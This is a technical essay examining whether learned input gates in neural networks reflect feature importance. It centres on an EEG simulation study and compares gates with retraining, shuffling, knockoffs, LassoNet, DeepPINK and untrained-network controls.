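For each of nine random seeds, Deshmukh and colleagues generated 32,768 new simulations for training and validation, and another 250 for testing. They trained ten networks per seed (90 in total): one without gates, one with sigmoid gates, one with softmax gates, and seven that each lacked one feature. The ten networks for each seed were tested on the same simulations, so differences between them don't come from easier test cases.

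Under retraining, a feature's importance is the drop in R² when the network is retrained without it, where R² is the share of variance in the true parameters that the network's estimates explain. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) recommends the same procedure for telescope data and calls it "entirely tractable" for about ten features. For larger sets of features, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Identification of Informative Features in Simulation-Based Inference*, offer a method that needs no retraining. They train a network to estimate how likely the features are for given parameters, then average out a feature to get the parameter estimates without it.

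The three complete networks reached the following R² values, averaged over the nine seeds:

| Parameter | No gates | Sigmoid gates | Softmax gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.778 |
| Input drive | 0.702 | 0.695 | 0.653 |
| Timescale | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.725 |
| Synaptic gain | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.885 |
| All four | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.761 |

The sigmoid gates made practically no difference to accuracy. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from gating as negligible, which slightly understates the effect of the softmax gates, since they lowered R² for every parameter. But all three networks had clearly learned the task. Their uncertainty estimates were also well calibrated, with 90% intervals that contained the true value 88% to 90% of the time. Poor prediction therefore can't explain what the gates did, although it could explain many of the failures on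 RING and XOR.

### The negative correlation

Retraining the network without total signal power lowered R² by 0.210, more than removing any other single feature did. The network's estimates then explained about 58% of the variance instead of 79%. The sigmoid gates nevertheless ranked total power last of the seven features.

Deshmukh and colleagues compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$, the correlation for seven features without ties is

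$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{7\,(7^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j d_j^2}{56}.$$

Exactly reversed rankings give a correlation of −1. Averaged over the nine seeds, the correlation was −0.607 for the sigmoid gates and −0.556 for the softmax gates. A correlation of −0.607 corresponds to a sum of squared differences of 90. A feature ranked first in one ranking and last in the other contributes 36 of that, so total power alone might explain the negative correlation.

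Deshmukh and colleagues checked this by leaving out each feature in turn and recalculating the correlation for the other six. These are some of the results:

| Features compared | Sigmoid gates | Softmax gates |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | −0.607 | −0.556 |
| Without total signal power | −0.410 | −0.410 |
| Without skewness | −0.581 | −0.562 |
| Without spectral slope | −0.771 | −0.575 |

Total power accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the correlation stays negative without it. Leaving out spectral slope makes the sigmoid correlation more negative, which suggests that the sigmoid gates and retraining agreed comparatively well on that feature.

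### The sign-flip test

Deshmukh and colleagues used a sign-flip test to check whether the average correlation differs from zero. Each of the nine seeds gives one correlation. If positive and negative correlations of the same size were equally likely, reversing the sign of any of the nine would give an equally likely set of results. There are $2^9 = 512$ ways to choose the signs, and the p-value is the share of these 512 sets whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

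The real set and its mirror image, with all nine signs reversed, always count towards this share, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/512, or 0.0039, however strong the effect is. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) explain in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that the smallest possible p-value in such tests depends on the number of rearrangements and is never zero.

Deshmukh and colleagues report a p-value of exactly 0.0039, so all nine correlations must have been negative. If any had been positive while the average was negative, reversing its sign would have given a more extreme average, and the p-value would have been higher. The p-value was also 0.0039 whichever feature they left out, so the correlation for the remaining six features was negative in every run as well.

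The test assumes that the nine values vary independently and symmetrically around zero if there is no real effect. In machine learning experiments, such values often aren't independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* shows that the same test gives too many false positives when researchers apply it to cross-validation folds, because the folds aren't independent. Deshmukh and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new training and test data for each seed.

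The nine runs are also dependent in a way that new data don't remove, because they all use the same simulator and the same seven features. The gates could settle on the same order in every run for a reason unrelated to importance, such as the shapes of the features' distributions. If that order happened to disagree with the retraining order, the correlation would be negative in all nine runs and the p-value would be 0.0039. This is a realistic possibility because the gate rankings were consistent between runs.

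So the nine seeds are good evidence that training this model again would give another negative correlation, but much weaker evidence that gates tend to reverse the order of importance in other models, because all nine used the same seven features. A random ordering of seven features would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.607 about one time in six.

### The score behind the gate ranking

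For the headline correlations, Deshmukh and colleagues multiplied each gate value by the average absolute value of its standardised feature. This product describes the typical size of what passes through the gate. However, the average absolute value depends only on the shape of the feature's distribution, so it can differ between features that are equally useful.

All standardised features have a standard deviation of 1, but their average absolute values differ. The average is 0.80 for a normal distribution and 0.71 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. It can be lower still for strongly skewed features. If the logarithm of a feature is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average after standardising the feature is 0.58.

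This is enough to change a ranking. A feature with a Laplace distribution and a gate of 0.80 gets a score of 0.57, slightly lower than a normally distributed feature with a gate of 0.72. The larger the differences in shape, the larger the differences between gates that the score can reverse. Total power may be a feature with this disadvantage, because power depends on the square of the signal's amplitude, which tends to produce a few very large values. (Taking the logarithm of power before standardising it would reduce the problem.)

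The gate values alone gave correlations of −0.298 for sigmoid gates and −0.214 for softmax gates. Removing the extra factor therefore eliminates at least half of the negative correlation. With seven features in random order, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.298 occurs about half the time.

Gate values can't replace retraining in this setting. A replacement would need a strong positive correlation, and neither version of the score had a positive correlation for either type of gate. The evidence that important features systematically receive smaller gates is less convincing, because much of it comes from a factor that training doesn't control. Anyone who quotes the −0.607 as a measurement of how gates behave should mention this factor.

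### One series of retrained networks

Deshmukh and colleagues seem to have measured the effect of removing each feature only once per seed, presumably in the network without gates, and compared both kinds of gate with the same retraining scores. This is an inference from the number of training runs. Three complete networks and seven networks with one feature missing, each trained with nine seeds, make 90 runs, whereas retraining all three designs without each feature would have brought the total to 216. The released code should show whether the inference is correct.

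If the inference is right, the benchmark describes how much an ungated network needs each feature. A network with sigmoid gates probably has similar needs, because the two predict about equally well, with R² values that differ by at most 0.007 for any parameter. It would be surprising if only one of them needed total power.

The substitution is less safe for features whose removal barely lowers accuracy, because small differences between designs could change their order. It is also less safe for the softmax gates, which reduced accuracy by themselves. Running the missing 126 networks would settle the question and take a little over six hours at the reported speed.

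### What retraining implies about the gated network

Deshmukh and colleagues do not report a permutation test, which would directly measure how much the gated networks rely on each feature. They could have run one without further training by shuffling each of the seven features in the test data and using the nine networks of each type they had already trained.

However, the retraining result does set a minimum for what this test would find. Shuffled values of total power contain no information about the recording they end up with. A network that receives them is in effect predicting from the other six features, with some random disturbance added. On average it can't do better than the best possible predictor $h$ that uses only those six:

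$$E\big[(y - f(x_j', x_{-j}))^2\big] \;\ge\; \min_h E\big[(y - h(x_{-j}))^2\big].$$

Here $f$ is the gated network, $x_j'$ is the shuffled feature and $x_{-j}$ are the other features. Retraining without total power is an attempt to find the best $h$, and it reached an R² of about 0.581. If that is close to the best achievable, shuffling total power must lower the R² of the sigmoid-gated network from 0.792 to 0.581 or less. The drop would be at least 0.21 for that network and at least 0.18 for the softmax-gated network.

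So the gated networks almost certainly depend heavily on total power, despite its small gate. Inferring from that gate that total power hardly matters would be wrong for the gated networks as well as the retrained ones. I think this is a stronger objection than the correlation to using gates as a measure of reliance, and it doesn't depend on the order of the other six features.

The same reasoning doesn't work in the other direction, because a feature can score near zero under retraining even if the gated network relies on it heavily, as with the duplicated thermometer reading. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that estimating the importance of one variable in a perfectly correlated group "should be an impossible inferential task". EEG features calculated from the same signal probably overlap a good deal. If two of the seven overlap almost completely and the gated network uses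 both, wide gates on them would count as errors in the comparison, even though the gates correctly showed what the network was using.

The order of the gates could therefore still match how much the gated network relies on each feature. For total power to belong in last place, shuffling each of the other six features would have to lower R² by more than shuffling total power does, and so by more than 0.21. This is possible, because shuffling can cause very large errors when features overlap, but it would have to happen for all six. How much the gated networks rely on each of those six remains untested until someone shuffles the features in those networks.

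*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares a transformer's attention weights with the results of a test on the trained model. The transformer was trained on a problem in number theory. Its inputs are numbers indexed by position, and its attention weights are highest for positions 11 and 13. The researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state and measures the effect on the output. Position 31 had the largest effect, although one of the attention heads they examined gave it a weight below 0.01. Position 13 came second, and position 11 wasn't in the top ten. The attention weights did correctly show that prime-numbered positions matter as a group. Because the patching used the same model that produced the attention weights, the mismatch can't come from a retrained model having found a substitute for a missing input.

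### Why a necessary feature could have a small gate

Deshmukh and colleagues say they have not established what their gates tracked. Several explanations fit their results, and the experiments they report don't distinguish between them.

The simplest explanation is that prediction didn't depend much on the size of the gates. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed checking this for attention by replacing the learned weights with equal ones and seeing whether performance falls. On two datasets of news texts, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, and they remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On a dataset of hospital discharge summaries, where the task was to recognise diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights helped somewhat there.

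The EEG experiment contains nearly the same check, because a network without gates treats all features as if their gates were 1. Its R² was 0.791, compared with 0.792 for the sigmoid gates. The gates evidently weren't needed, and there was no penalty on open gates, so training may have put little pressure on the network to give useful features larger gates than useless ones. The gates could still have been informative, since a gate can follow a feature's usefulness without improving accuracy, but this result removes the main reason to expect that.

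A small gate on total power might do no harm, because larger downstream weights can compensate for it. When gates vary between recordings, fixed weights can't undo every change exactly, but they can undo a reduction that is about the same for all recordings. Comparing the gates with the effective weights, averaged over recordings, would show how much of the mismatch comes from this rescaling. If total power had a small gate but the largest effective weights, little of the mismatch would remain unexplained.

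The gating network also received total power, so information about it could have reached the output through the gates on other features, as in the encoding results for L2X. One could test this by shuffling total power only in the gating network's input, then separately only in the main network's input. A large loss of accuracy in the first case would show that the network uses total power to set the gates. Training did not penalize open gates, so it did not favor closing a feature's gate and passing its information through the others. Rescaling therefore seems the more likely explanation, but both could occur at once.

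Jain and Wallace's explanation for why attention was misleading in their networks fits the EEG model less well. They suspected that the earlier layers had already mixed information from all the words, so the weight on the word "waste" applied to a vector that also described its neighbours. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention correlated much more strongly with gradients (0.48 to 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47). Serrano and Smith similarly found that attention ranked items about as well as gradients, or better, in networks without such mixing. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also reports that attention in transformers was much more informative with one layer than with many.

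The failure of the gates in the EEG model suggests that putting weights directly on the inputs isn't enough to make them a measure of importance. Each gate multiplies a named feature before the main network mixes the features, so one might expect the gates to do better than attention in a deep network. But the main network has five transform layers after the gates, while only one layer followed the attention weights in Jain and Wallace's simpler networks. The extra layers give the EEG model far more ways to use a feature that a gate has scaled down.

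### Checking only the features with large gates

Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, test the trained network in a way the EEG study doesn't. Their model forecasts deaths in armed conflicts from many features, such as recent violence, drought and population. Each feature has a fixed, non-negative gate, and a penalty encourages small gate values. The gate can exceed 1, so it isn't a sigmoid gate. After training, they set one gate to zero, leave everything else unchanged, and calculate how much the squared error of the forecasts rises.

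Closing a gate directly tests what the trained model loses without that feature, and it doesn't require retraining. Because the gates are fixed, closing one blocks the feature completely. Iacus and colleagues explicitly distinguish this measure from the size of the gates, and also test how the forecast changes when a feature rises by 10%.

However, their procedure applies both tests only to the features with the largest 10% of gates, so it can show that a feature with a large gate matters little but would miss one that matters a lot despite a small gate. For the conflict in eastern Congo, features describing recent violence had gates of 0.35 to 0.50, while population, economic activity and other slowly changing features had gates of 0.00 to 0.13. Iacus and colleagues conclude that the slowly changing features add little to short-term forecasts once the model has data on recent violence.

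That may well be true, since a country's population hardly changes from month to month and recent violence is an obvious predictor of more violence. A gate of exactly zero would be conclusive, but for a gate of 0.13 the conclusion depends on interpreting gate size in the same way that failed for total signal power. Closing those gates as well would test it, and would require one more set of forecasts per feature.

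## Ways to constrain and check a gate before calling it importance

An important feature can have a small gate because the weights after the gate can grow to compensate. One remedy is to limit those weights during training.

### Bounding the first-layer weights

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a linear model to an ordinary network $g_W$:

$$f(x) = \sum_j \theta_j x_j + g_W(x).$$

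Training minimises the prediction loss plus $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$, but the first-layer weights must satisfy

$$|W_{jk}| \le M\,|\theta_j| \quad \text{for every unit } k,$$

where $W_{jk}$ is the weight from feature $j$ to unit $k$ and the user chooses $M$. With $M = 10$ and $\theta_j = 0.05$, no first-layer weight on the feature can exceed 0.5. If $\theta_j$ is 0, all these weights are 0 too, and the feature can't affect the output at all. Setting $M$ to 0 leaves only the lasso, and a very large $M$ leaves an ordinary network.

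Making a gate ten times smaller and its downstream weights ten times larger leaves a gated network's predictions unchanged. In LassoNet, making $\theta_j$ ten times smaller changes the linear part of the prediction and also lowers the limit on the first-layer weights by a factor of ten, so those weights can't compensate.

Later layers can still amplify a feature whose first-layer weights are small, because LassoNet doesn't penalise those layers and ReLU units allow weights to be scaled down in one layer and up in the next without changing the output. A feature with a tiny $\theta_j$ can therefore have a large nonlinear effect, so the size of a nonzero $\theta_j$ doesn't measure importance.

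Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros. *Ensembled sparse-input hierarchical networks for high-dimensional datasets* (2020), which also scales each input by a learned factor, notes this about Adam. After each gradient step, LassoNet applies a second step that shrinks $\theta_j$, sets it to 0 if the feature's weights are small enough, and enforces the bound. This second step also depends on the first-layer weights, so a feature with no linear effect can survive if those weights are large.

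That may be why LassoNet did well on XOR, where neither feature has a linear effect. In *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, it found 82% of the relevant features on XOR and 35% on RING, compared with 67% and 21% for sigmoid CancelOut. (LassoNet also chose its penalty by cross-validation, which probably helped.)

To choose the number of features, Lemhadri and colleagues first train the network on all of them. They then raise $\lambda$ in small steps, continuing from the current weights, until no features are left. This produces a series of models and takes about as much computation as training one model. When they added 13 noise features to the 13 real ones in the Boston housing data, the model with the lowest test error kept 13 features, 12 of them real.

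### A proof that selection succeeds with enough data

A selection method is consistent if it almost certainly picks exactly the right features once there is enough data. More precisely, for any $\delta > 0$ there must be a sample size beyond which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every relevant feature has at least one nonzero first-layer weight and every irrelevant feature has none.

Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Their method trains the network twice. The first run can use the ordinary group lasso, which penalises the length $|W_j|$ of each feature's first-layer weight vector. The second run uses the penalty

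$$\zeta \sum_j \frac{|W_j|}{|\hat{W}_j|^{\gamma}},$$

where $\hat{W}_j$ is the vector from the first run. If $\gamma = 2$ and the first run gives two features lengths of 2 and 0.1, the second run penalises the weaker one 400 times as heavily. This pushes irrelevant features to zero without shrinking the relevant ones much.

The first proof requires the network that generated the data to have no redundant units. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, drop this requirement and extend the result to deep networks. They still assume that:

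- the cases are independent, and a network of the same architecture generated the outcomes, apart from random noise;
- the features have a positive, continuous probability density throughout a bounded region, which rules out exact copies and also yes/no features;
- the activation functions are analytic, as tanh is, which excludes ReLU;
- the network and the number of features stay fixed while the sample grows;
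- training finds the lowest possible value of the penalised loss.

The last assumption is hard to check for a deep network, and the theorem doesn't establish how many cases are enough in practice. Dinh and Ho also ran simulations in which a network with three hidden layers generated the data. With 5,000 cases and ten relevant features out of 50, the two-step method picked exactly the right features in 63 of 100 runs, while the ordinary group lasso never did. In all but one run, the group lasso kept every relevant feature but also kept at least one irrelevant one.

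A gated network with squared penalties on both the gates and the downstream weights solves the group lasso problem, so the group lasso failure that Dinh and Ho reported also matters for gates. They chose the penalty strength by prediction error, which may have contributed to the failure, since a few useless features do little harm to predictions. People often tune gates the same way.

### Fake features as a control

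Neither method limits how many false selections to expect from a finite dataset. The usual measure is the false discovery rate (FDR). If a method selects $V$ irrelevant and $S$ relevant features, then

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{V+S}\right],$$

where the fraction counts as 0 if the method selects nothing.

Knockoffs control this rate by comparing each feature with a fake counterpart that keeps its correlations with the other features. A shuffled copy isn't enough because it loses these correlations. If an irrelevant feature is correlated with age, and age matters, the irrelevant feature can look useful and score higher than its shuffled copy. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the real features contain.

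*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) summarises the main versions of knockoffs. Barber and Candès's original version works for linear models with at least as many cases as features. The later "model-X" knockoffs allow any relationship between the features and the outcome, but they require knowing the joint distribution of the features.

Suppose a researcher trains a network on ten features and their ten knockoffs. For each feature, $D_j$ is its importance score minus the score of its knockoff:

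| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D_j$ | 5.1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with $D_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have $D_j \ge t$. The rule picks the smallest cutoff $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{D_j \le -t\}}{\#\{D_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

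where $q$ is the target rate. With $q = 0.2$, a cutoff of 1.4 gives 1/6, or 0.17, which is low enough. A cutoff of 0.9 gives 2/6, and the smaller cutoffs also fail. The researcher selects features A to F. The target is an average over repeated studies, so more than 20% of these particular six could still be false.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method doesn't work for small sets of features. With $q = 0.1$, it must select at least ten features or none, so it could never select any of Deshmukh and colleagues' seven EEG features.

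The guarantee doesn't depend on a good importance score, so even raw gates would work, as long as the knockoffs are valid and training treats each feature and its knockoff alike. Rescaling would then mainly reduce the method's power, the share of relevant features it finds.

But knockoffs don't show what an existing network relies on. They require a new network with twice as many inputs, and they treat a feature as irrelevant if it adds nothing to the others, so they answer nearly the same question as retraining. When two features are exact copies, the standard construction in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) makes each knockoff identical to its original, so neither copy can outscore its knockoff. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, each knockoff has a correlation of 0.8 with its original, which makes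 it hard for even a relevant feature to outscore its knockoff.

### DeepPINK and the evidence against it

*DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) applies knockoffs to deep networks. An ordinary network given both features and knockoffs often found few or none of the relevant features, so DeepPINK adds a filter for each pair. The filter passes on $z_j x_j + \tilde{z}_j \tilde{x}_j$, where $x_j$ is the feature, $\tilde{x}_j$ is its knockoff, and $z_j$ and $\tilde{z}_j$ are the filter weights. The two weights start equal and compete during training. Each input's score is its filter weight multiplied by the downstream weights, so the score doesn't change if the filter weight grows and the next layer's weights shrink to match.

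The DeepPINK simulations used 1,000 cases, 50 to 3,000 normally distributed features and a target FDR of 20%. For linear outcomes, DeepPINK found at least 95% of the relevant features with an FDR below 5%. When the outcome was half the cube of a weighted sum of the features, it found at least 98%, with an FDR of at most 13%.

*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* found that only 17.4% of DeepPINK's top-ranked features were relevant on both RING and XOR, where guessing gives about 18%. On the causal graph, DeepPINK found none of the seven causes, and its predictions were no better than chance. These results show that DeepPINK can fail to find relevant features, but not that it exceeds its target error rate, because the benchmark scored the ranking without applying the knockoff cutoff.

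DeepPINK's scoring method may be part of the problem. It multiplies the downstream weights along each path to the output and adds up the products, ignoring the nonlinear functions in between. If a network computes $|x|$ as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, the products along the two paths are 1 and −1, so the score for $x$ is 0 even though $x$ determines the output. Similar cancellation is likely on RING, where both large and small values of a feature can put a point in the ring. A cubed sum avoids this problem because it moves in only one direction as a given feature increases.

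Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, avoid having to know the distribution of the features. They replace feature $x_j$ with two noisy versions, $x_j + c_j z_j$ and $x_j - c_j z_j$, where $z_j$ is random noise. They choose $c_j$ to make the two versions as independent as possible given the other features. If the trained network gives them scores $a$ and $b$, the mirror statistic is

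$$|a+b| - |a-b|.$$

A relevant feature should get similar scores for both versions, such as 0.5 and 0.4, which give 0.8. An irrelevant one might get 0.1 and −0.15, which give −0.2. The cutoff works as it does for knockoffs, but without the added 1.

In simulations with 500 features, an outcome based on a cubed sum, and a target FDR of 10%, the mirrors found 83% to 87% of the relevant features with an FDR of 5% to 9%. DeepPINK found 41% to 59% with an FDR of 8% to 16%. Lu and colleagues' own simulations of DeepPINK had used a looser target and given every relevant feature the same strength. Mirrors use the same kind of path score as DeepPINK, so they could also miss U-shaped effects.

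Xing and colleagues then simulated outcomes from the genes of 292 real tomato plants, with a target FDR of 20%. With 2,000 features, the two versions of the mirrors had FDRs of 30% and 35%, and DeepPINK had 24%. They describe the 30% as slightly inflated, which seems an understatement for a rate 1.5 times the target. With real features, the reliability of a stated error rate depends on the quality of the fake features.

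### Changing one feature in the trained network

Iacus and colleagues close one gate at a time in their trained forecasting model. They then calculate the relative rise in squared error for each forecast and average these ratios, which can mislead.

Suppose closing a gate raises the squared error from 100 to 110 in a violent month and from 0.01 to 0.05 in a quiet one. The relative rises are 10% and 400%, which average 205%, although the total error rises by 10%. Quiet months are common in conflict data, and dividing the total rise by the total original error prevents their small errors from inflating the result.

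They also write that four features in Rwanda have an ablation importance above 0.4, and that leaving them out would have raised the error by 40%. But their chart divides each country's values by that country's largest value. If the 0.4 comes from this chart, as seems likely, it means 40% of the increase in error caused by leaving out the country's most influential feature.

Closing gates one at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. If a network predicts "ill" when either of two identical tests is positive, closing one gate doesn't change the prediction, and the network's dependence on the tests shows only when both gates are closed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, discussed below, describes the same problem inside larger networks, where other pathways can take over from a deleted component.

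With computed gates, closing a feature's gate doesn't stop the feature from influencing the other gates. Shuffling the raw feature before it reaches either network disrupts both its direct effect and its effect through the other gates. If closing the gate changes predictions little and shuffling changes them a lot, the feature probably acts through other gates. A small difference may only reflect that shuffling usually disturbs predictions more than setting a feature to its average.

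### New seeds and untrained networks

When a model receives two copies of a feature, the copy with the larger gate changes between runs. Repeating training with new random seeds would reveal this, but it would not reveal an error that recurs in every run, such as the small gate on total signal power in the EEG study.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing results with those from a network that has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

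The paper gives a similar example for BERT, a language model. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of each BERT layer predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing. But at every layer, their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of classifiers trained on BERT models with random weights.

The test calculates some statistic $T$ for the trained network and for $B$ control networks. With gates, $T$ could be the correlation between gate size and the effect of shuffling. The p-value is

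$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{control}} \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1},$$

so 19 controls are enough to reach 0.05.

When fixed gates all start at the same value, an untrained network has no ranking to compare with the trained one. The comparison is more useful when a score includes something besides the gate, as in the EEG study. With equal gates, that study's score would rank features only by the shapes of their distributions. If that ranking resembled the published one, training would have contributed little to the published ranking.

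Training the same network on shuffled labels is a stricter control for fixed gates, because training can change the gates' values. Any resulting ranking must come from the penalties, the features' distributions or chance patterns in the data. This control still can't show whether the gates rank useful features correctly.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Close one gate | A small gate on a feature the network needs, or a large gate on one it barely uses | Influence through computed gates; features that substitute for each other |
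| Close all small gates together | Useful information behind small gates | Which feature is responsible; influence through computed gates |
| Shuffle the raw feature | Dependence by either route | Whether a new model would need the feature; exaggerates with correlated features |
| Repeat with new seeds | Rankings that depend on chance | Errors that recur in every run |
| Untrained network | Rankings due to the design or the features' distributions | Distortions that arise during training |
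| Training on shuffled labels | Rankings due to penalties or fitting noise | A wrong order among useful features |
| Knockoffs or mirrors | Selected features that add nothing to the others | What the original network uses |
| Retrain without the feature | Whether the task needs the feature | Dependence on a feature that has a substitute |

### Costs

For $d$ features, the checks need roughly the following, apart from one ordinary pass to measure the original error:

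| Method | Passes through the test data | Further training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Close each gate in turn | $d$ | none |
| Close all small gates together | 1 | none |
| Shuffle each feature ten times | $10d$ | none |
| Use $S$ seeds in total | $S-1$ | $S-1$ |
| $B$ untrained networks | $B$ | none |
| $B$ networks with shuffled labels | $B$ | $B$ |
| DeepPINK, one set of knockoffs | none | 1, with $2d$ inputs |
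| Gaussian mirrors, all features together | none | 1, with $2d$ inputs |
| Gaussian mirrors, one feature at a time | none | $d$ |
| Retrain without each feature | $d$ | $d$ |

The number of passes given for the two kinds of control network assumes a statistic that needs only one pass. Correlating the gates with the effects of shuffling would require shuffling every feature in every control network too. Every control with shuffled labels also needs a full training run, because training sets the gates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such controls needn't take much compute for the many methods that explain a network after training, since these require no retraining.

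Among the methods that build selection into training, LassoNet needs about one training run for each value of $M$, and the adaptive group lasso needs two for each combination of penalty strengths. Some knockoff methods need much more computation. Liao and colleagues measure a weight's importance by the largest penalty at which it stays nonzero. This requires retraining at every penalty value, which they acknowledge can take a lot of computation. One of their methods also repeats the training many times and selects features by vote.

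Shuffling each of the seven EEG features ten times would take 70 passes per network through 250 test simulations. Training 19 control networks on shuffled labels would take about an hour, at three minutes each.

With 100,000 features, closing each gate in turn could be slow. Closing all the small gates at once takes a single pass, and if the error barely rises, those features together contribute little through their gated values. If it does rise, closing half of them at a time can help locate the features responsible. Testing a random sample is less informative. If none of 60 randomly chosen small gates matters, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the small gates do, but that could still include nearly 5,000 features.
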